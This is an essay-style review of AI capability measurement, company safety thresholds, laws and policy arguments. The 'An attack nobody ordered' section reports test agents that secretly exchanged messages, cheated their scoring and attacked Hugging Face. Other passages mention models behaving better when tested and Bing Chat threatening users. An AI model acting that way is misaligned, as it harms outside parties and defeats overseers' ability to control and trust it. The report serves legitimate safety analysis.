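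log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When P is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model's horizon at 80% success is only about 13 minutes, so it is very important to know which success rate a quoted horizon uses.

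*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

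One reason is that there are too few hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When models pass almost every task, estimates of their ability depend on the few long tasks that remain. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Making longer tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

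In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this noise affected her own forecast. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the 12-hour estimate had convinced her that this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction. It comes from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast may have been better than she thought in March.

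The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in these times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. So the trend can show roughly when models will reach a given level, but it is a poor basis for a rule that depends on the exact horizon. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which the reanalysis could not test.

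Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model that could do the shortest of these could therefore soon do most of the rest, and its horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in ability. They found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

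The biggest assumption is that progress on these tasks carries over to other work. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models to do better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, a gap that large suggests that a horizon of 27 hours does not mean a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

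### Passing the parts and doing the whole

Evaluators often cannot test a dangerous capability directly, because the test would be illegal or disastrous. They test component skills instead, such as answering questions about viruses or finding flaws in a practice program.

A model can pass tests of each skill a task requires and still fail at the whole task. Suppose a project has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model will complete all twenty steps only 12% of the time. Raising its success rate on each step to 99% would increase that to 82%. A real project also involves deciding what the steps are and noticing when one has gone wrong, which tests of separate skills mostly leave out.

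Recent results on ordinary work show this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its own AI capabilities index. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

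But a model that fails one of the parts can still be dangerous, because a person can supply the missing skill. An experienced microbiologist would need different help than a beginner would. An attacker who can easily try again may also need only one success in a hundred attempts.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial comes closer to the feared outcome because it measures *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a harmful or related task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The trial tested whether AI models that score highly on written biology tests can also help beginners do practical work.

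In the summer of 2025 the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants made only a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

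The main question was how many participants would complete the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

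The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial shows that the models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

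The secondary results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models gave clear instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in genetic design that beginners could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

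The forecasters overestimated AI in biology, whereas the 2026 panel underestimated it in software. Both groups may have erred because they relied too much on recent impressions, which for biology came from written tests.

The result is a weak guide to current models. The trial ended in August 2025, and if software time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since then, they have grown about twentyfold. This shows how quickly a trial can go out of date, although software time horizons don't measure biological skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. However, the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did simplified versions of some tasks.

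Such trials are getting harder to repeat because people working without AI are no longer a natural comparison group. METR ran randomised trials in which experienced programmers did some of their work with AI and some without, and found that early-2025 models slowed them down. When METR tried again with newer models, some programmers declined to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the new trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

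*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) later tested another design, in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design solves the problem of finding volunteers, but it measures only the difference between the two models, not how much either one helps.

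### An attack nobody ordered

Incidents are the evidence closest to the feared outcome, because something harmful has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI.

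According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat. This cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined even though nobody had told them to attack the company.

The incident is strong evidence about capability because the target was real, whereas a laboratory test leaves doubt about whether a model could do the same against a real target. The agents divided up work, shared discoveries and kept going for days against a real company. But they were running in large numbers on OpenAI's computers, so the incident does not show what one agent could do alone, or what a criminal with much less computing power could do with the same model.

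The incident provides less clear evidence about inclination, meaning what AI systems tend to do when they can choose. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents' most common aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and at least one described the attack as malicious and did not take part.

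There is little sign that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone, but this is only partly reassuring, because they attacked an outside company for the sake of a test score. Many people who worry about losing control of AI predict that a system pursuing an ordinary goal will do harmful things because they are useful. The incident is evidence for this mechanism, though it doesn't show how often it operates. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't be used to estimate that, because the agents were reading one another's messages and so were not independent cases. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model that was unusually persistent.

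OpenAI and the investigators agreed to restrict the investigation to the agents' behaviour, and it did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Nearly all the data came from one week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. According to The Decoder, which also mentions similar cases at Anthropic, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what caused the most serious ones. Without a consistent record, a rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is behaving worse, that people are using it more, or that companies are looking harder for incidents.

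### Why a clean result can mislead

If a test finds no dangerous capability, the testers may have failed to bring it out. Researchers call this weak *elicitation*. In the biology trial, participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work. More skilled users, or better software around the same model, might have achieved more. Models can also often detect tests and behave better during them.

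A capability may also appear abruptly. In the twenty-step project, this can happen without any sudden change in the model. As the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing rises from 12% to 82%. Someone who recorded only finished projects would have seen little until late. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University argued that many apparent jumps in AI capability came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. It is therefore better to record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, and to watch for improvement before anyone finishes.

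Developers would have more time to prepare if they could predict a large model's abilities before training it. They can already predict its average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly with more computing power, by training a few small models and extending the curve. In 2023 OpenAI used this approach to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. But some skills were still hard to predict. On one reasoning test, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

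More recent work uses results from many models on many tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian's version is better than the standard method at predicting results on tasks that were not used to fit it. But it still lacks results for the tasks people most want to know about, which are longer than any in the data. Tasks may be about equally hard across another range of lengths, and if so, time horizons could again jump with little warning. The forecasts also have to allow for what companies do after the initial training, because a company that trains a model intensively on one skill can make that skill improve much faster than the small models suggested.

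### Does AI have a neutron count?

In 1939, a low enough neutron count would have ruled out a chain reaction in uranium. No single measurement could rule out all the dangers of AI, because they arise in different ways. A model that is useless to a beginner in a biology laboratory may still be excellent at hacking. Hacking is the easiest danger to measure because evaluators can have a model try to break into a practice network, but they have no safe equivalent for biological weapons.

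The closest parallel to the neutron count is a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, without extra chips or staff, progress could feed on itself like a chain reaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to find out whether this is happening. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration.

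A doubling of research speed with AI's help would not show that progress will keep accelerating like a nuclear chain reaction. Research could settle at the faster pace if each further improvement were harder to find. Telling these outcomes apart would require several measurements over time and some way to separate the effect of AI from that of more computing power. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

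The neutron measurements were also easy to repeat, as the teams in New York and Paris showed. By contrast, outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

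## Which AI thresholds exist, and what has happened when they were reached?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A *threshold* is a stated level of AI capability, or of computing power, that triggers a stated response. Companies have written thresholds since 2023, and some laws now contain them. Anthropic's immediate response was only to say that it was evaluating the implications, though an earlier version of its policy would probably have required much more.

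### The expert adviser

Most company thresholds began as part of an *if-then commitment*, a promise or rule that if an AI system shows capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he worked through the example of an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

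The threshold in Karnofsky's example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about the danger could accept this, since the safeguards would add little burden if the capability never came.

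Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make a real weapon with and without the model. Karnofsky suggested substitutes. One is a laboratory trial with a harmless germ, like the one Hong and colleagues later ran. Another is a set of written biology questions, which is informative mainly when a model fails it.

The test also has to give a warning before the capability arrives, so Karnofsky recommended leaving a margin by starting safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. If progress were twice as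 fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how large the margin should be. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Staff instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold, which is more flexible but leaves more to their judgement.

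### What the companies watch for

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices (High) | Enough help to groups with modest resources to add severe harm |
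| New biological or chemical weapons | Replacing the rare experts who could design them | Helping an expert design a highly dangerous one (Critical) | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided (Critical) | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Doubling the pace of progress, or replacing all research staff | Fully automated research (Critical) | Substantially faster progress, or automating any research team |
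| AI acting against its developers | Able to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Studied, but no threshold | Able to undermine human control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

Companies differ more in how they respond to thresholds than in the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Google's original 2024 framework promised to pause development or release if safeguards were not ready, or to add other measures, such as more precise tests. Anthropic promises specific safeguards but makes no general promise to stop.

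All three companies judge their own models. Outside reviewers can comment but cannot overrule the company. Anthropic requires an outside review when it has met its threshold for AI research and redactions prevent the public from assessing its conclusions.

### When Anthropic could not rule out the danger

Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not show that the risk was low. The safeguards included filters to block help with weapons and limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal.

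Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that people were more likely to get help with weapons by getting around its filters than through theft by one of the few employees with the necessary skills. That argument is reasonable for this danger, but when a company changes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

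In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the commitment made the filters much harder to defeat than they would otherwise have been, because it gave the many teams that had to cooperate a common goal. He is less sure that the result justified the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from ordinary security improvements.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High for biology without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. Google added safeguards that August after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level for biological and chemical weapons.

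The judgement has since become firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Anthropic sells the version with stricter filters to everyone and offers the other to vetted users. So by Anthropic's own assessment, something close to the capability in Karnofsky's example now exists, and the company has responded with safeguards and kept selling the model.

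### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

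Anthropic's stated reason was the risk that less careful competitors would get ahead and set the pace, while the cautious company lost its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers once AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models to a similar effect. He also thought the old policy was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

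Critics object that a promise means little if a company withdraws it shortly before it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but replies that a rigid promise can force a company into actions that do little for safety. He also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he concedes that the company had let people believe the commitment was binding.

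In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said it had met the successor to the research threshold that worried Karnofsky. This partly supports both sides. The old promise would probably have required a long pause by now, as he predicted, and removing it made the kind of difference that critics feared.

The current policy still requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It says it would still strongly consider pausing voluntarily.

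### A threshold met by expectation

Thresholds are hard to write, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split this into two levels. By February 2026 it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the lower level, the ability to automate entry-level research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

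The current version of the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress, where automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

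In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI is doing much of the work. For example, the threshold is not met if progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI and AI only brings it back to normal. The company wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They also agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models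 were low, so they treated the threshold as an early warning, separate from the danger itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's evidence that the company had already crossed it.

In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model. Forecasts also make sense for an early warning, because the research behind a trend is already finished by the time the trend appears in test results. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, some of which it has redacted.

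Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met include keeping central records of all critical AI development, having AI search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and working on unusually ambitious security projects. None of these plans requires the company to slow down.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the Critical level, to allow time for further safeguards. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the attack on Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never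 before paused any development for safety reasons.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with preparing the model for release.

This is the clearest case so far of a capability threshold contributing to a halt, and OpenAI acted before it had conclusive evidence. But the attack on Hugging Face came only weeks earlier, so it is hard to know whether the threshold would have been enough to cause a halt by itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework at the same time. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% more computing power.

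The next pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had cut off live internet access during frontier training and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

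### A six-week delay, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

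The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the next model can benefit from what staff learn.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this rule, if the company kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Because the wait applies to every new model, it can have more effect than a longer delay to one training run.

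These estimates come from a model, have wide uncertainty, and don't account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the delay does very little to slow AI down. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

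### Promises nobody wrote down

Another argument for pausing relies on commitments that people could have made earlier. Suppose someone in 2020 had written that developers must pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share their aims. Models have now done these things or come close. Some critics therefore want companies to pause as if they had made that promise, until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They say companies should do this even if some of the cases are ambiguous, because a precaution should start when a system looks potentially dangerous.

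Listing warning signs in advance is a useful check on shifting standards. In 2020, many people would surely have listed an attack by hundreds of AI agents on an outside company. But their lists would also have contained mistakes. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead.

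An old warning sign should not trigger an automatic pause, because people have since learned from models that weren't available when the sign was proposed. But companies should at least have to explain why the sign no longer matters.

### Triggers in law

The European Union and California use computing power as a trigger because it is easier to measure than capability. Developers can roughly estimate it before a training run begins. But computing power does not show what the finished model can do, and better training methods weaken this trigger over time, as they would a limit on chips.

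| Law | Trigger | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The developer notifies the European Commission, which can reject its objections or designate other models | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | The developer assesses the risks and state officials enforce the law | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports |

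A model that crosses either threshold remains legal. Both laws mostly require developers to investigate and disclose, which is a fairly small demand when the evidence is weak. The laws also apply to some models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both, covers certain internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight.

The US government has intervened more forcefully and with less explanation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary system that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The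 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

Officials judge these cases themselves, with no published threshold to check their decisions against. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Amodei proposes letting the government block both releases and internal training, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

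Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, which Congress has not passed. According to its sponsors, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The agency would monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise the removal of those capabilities.

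The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test in full. The other covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That is plausible because current models already match people on a wide range of tasks, and the agency or a court would have to decide what counts as a broad range.

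## What evidence would justify which AI intervention?

Sanders and Casar would halt advanced AI development on the evidence available now, while California and the EU mostly ask developers for information. People on different sides have often read the same test results but disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. They give four main answers.

### Make society harder to hurt

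In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, instead of restricting who may develop powerful models.

Their argument depends partly on where a defence works best. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA works against terrorists whether or not they use AI. Limiting who has powerful models is a single barrier that fails if one model leaks or someone learns to train one cheaply.

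Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of catastrophic risk. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, and they include a catastrophic loss of control over AI. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. But the astronomers had precise models, whereas people who estimate AI risk have neither models nor similar past events to work from, and their figures vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

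The AI Futures Project makes the main objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do no longer apply. Defences built for today's attackers might then fail at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system will have to prove itself on unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that companies will shut down systems that misbehave. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply, because the agents were still undergoing tests. Gradual adoption also offers little protection against automated AI research, which a company can adopt internally without waiting for the rest of the economy.

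In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has barely invested in resilience. They warn that continued neglect could force officials to adopt harsher, less effective measures.

### Match the rule to the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, argued in 2024 that any "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. The group added members and developed the idea in 2025.

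The group does not insist on proof of past harm. Health officials rely mainly on trials and observational data, but economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts, and AI policy needs its own standard. The group asks about *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. It also wants governments to produce better evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure and tracking harm afterwards. It favors legal protection for outside researchers, because they often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

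This approach lets rules become stricter as evidence accumulates. The group also points to if-then rules like those Karnofsky described, which governments already use in fiscal and disaster policy.

Casper and colleagues object that calls for more evidence often serve as an excuse for delay, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They found the 2024 proposals too vague to act on and complained that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The enlarged group answered much of this criticism by declaring its members' interests, discussing the tobacco example and making specific proposals. But it still did not say which evidence would justify a strong measure. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that people serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers.

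### Treat ignorance as a reason to act

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule now.

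Waiting for evidence may not produce it, because companies control much of the information and have reasons to withhold it. Microsoft never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, since the documents might be used against them in court. A good record can also mislead, as Challenger's nine successful flights did before the shuttle exploded in 1986.

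Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. Courts could also compare a company's safety records with its competitors', which would reward careful companies.

Critics fear that such rules would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, and that the reports would lead to stricter laws only if legislators found the information persuasive. This answers the second fear well, but a report cannot stop a dangerous project, so process rules will only document the danger if it develops faster than legislators respond.

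### Prohibit first

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

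Hardin also reports the institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% did not want a race to build it. His claim goes beyond the poll, which found that 5% supported the current lack of regulation.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the institute's director, Aguirre (2025), argues that people could not reliably control a system that exceeded them in autonomy, breadth and intelligence at once. He would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three qualities. He would also require safety guarantees before anyone developed the most capable systems. He thinks more limited tools could provide most of what people want from AI.

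Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, gave the main objections in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate. He said that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover beneficial systems. He also said that researchers might have to build much of a superintelligent system to learn whether it was safe, and that a ban would give that work to a single officially approved group, which would then hold dangerous power. He added that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet known standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash.

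Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms and require companies to convince independent experts that the chance of each was small enough. He said that the builder of a nuclear reactor, for example, must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

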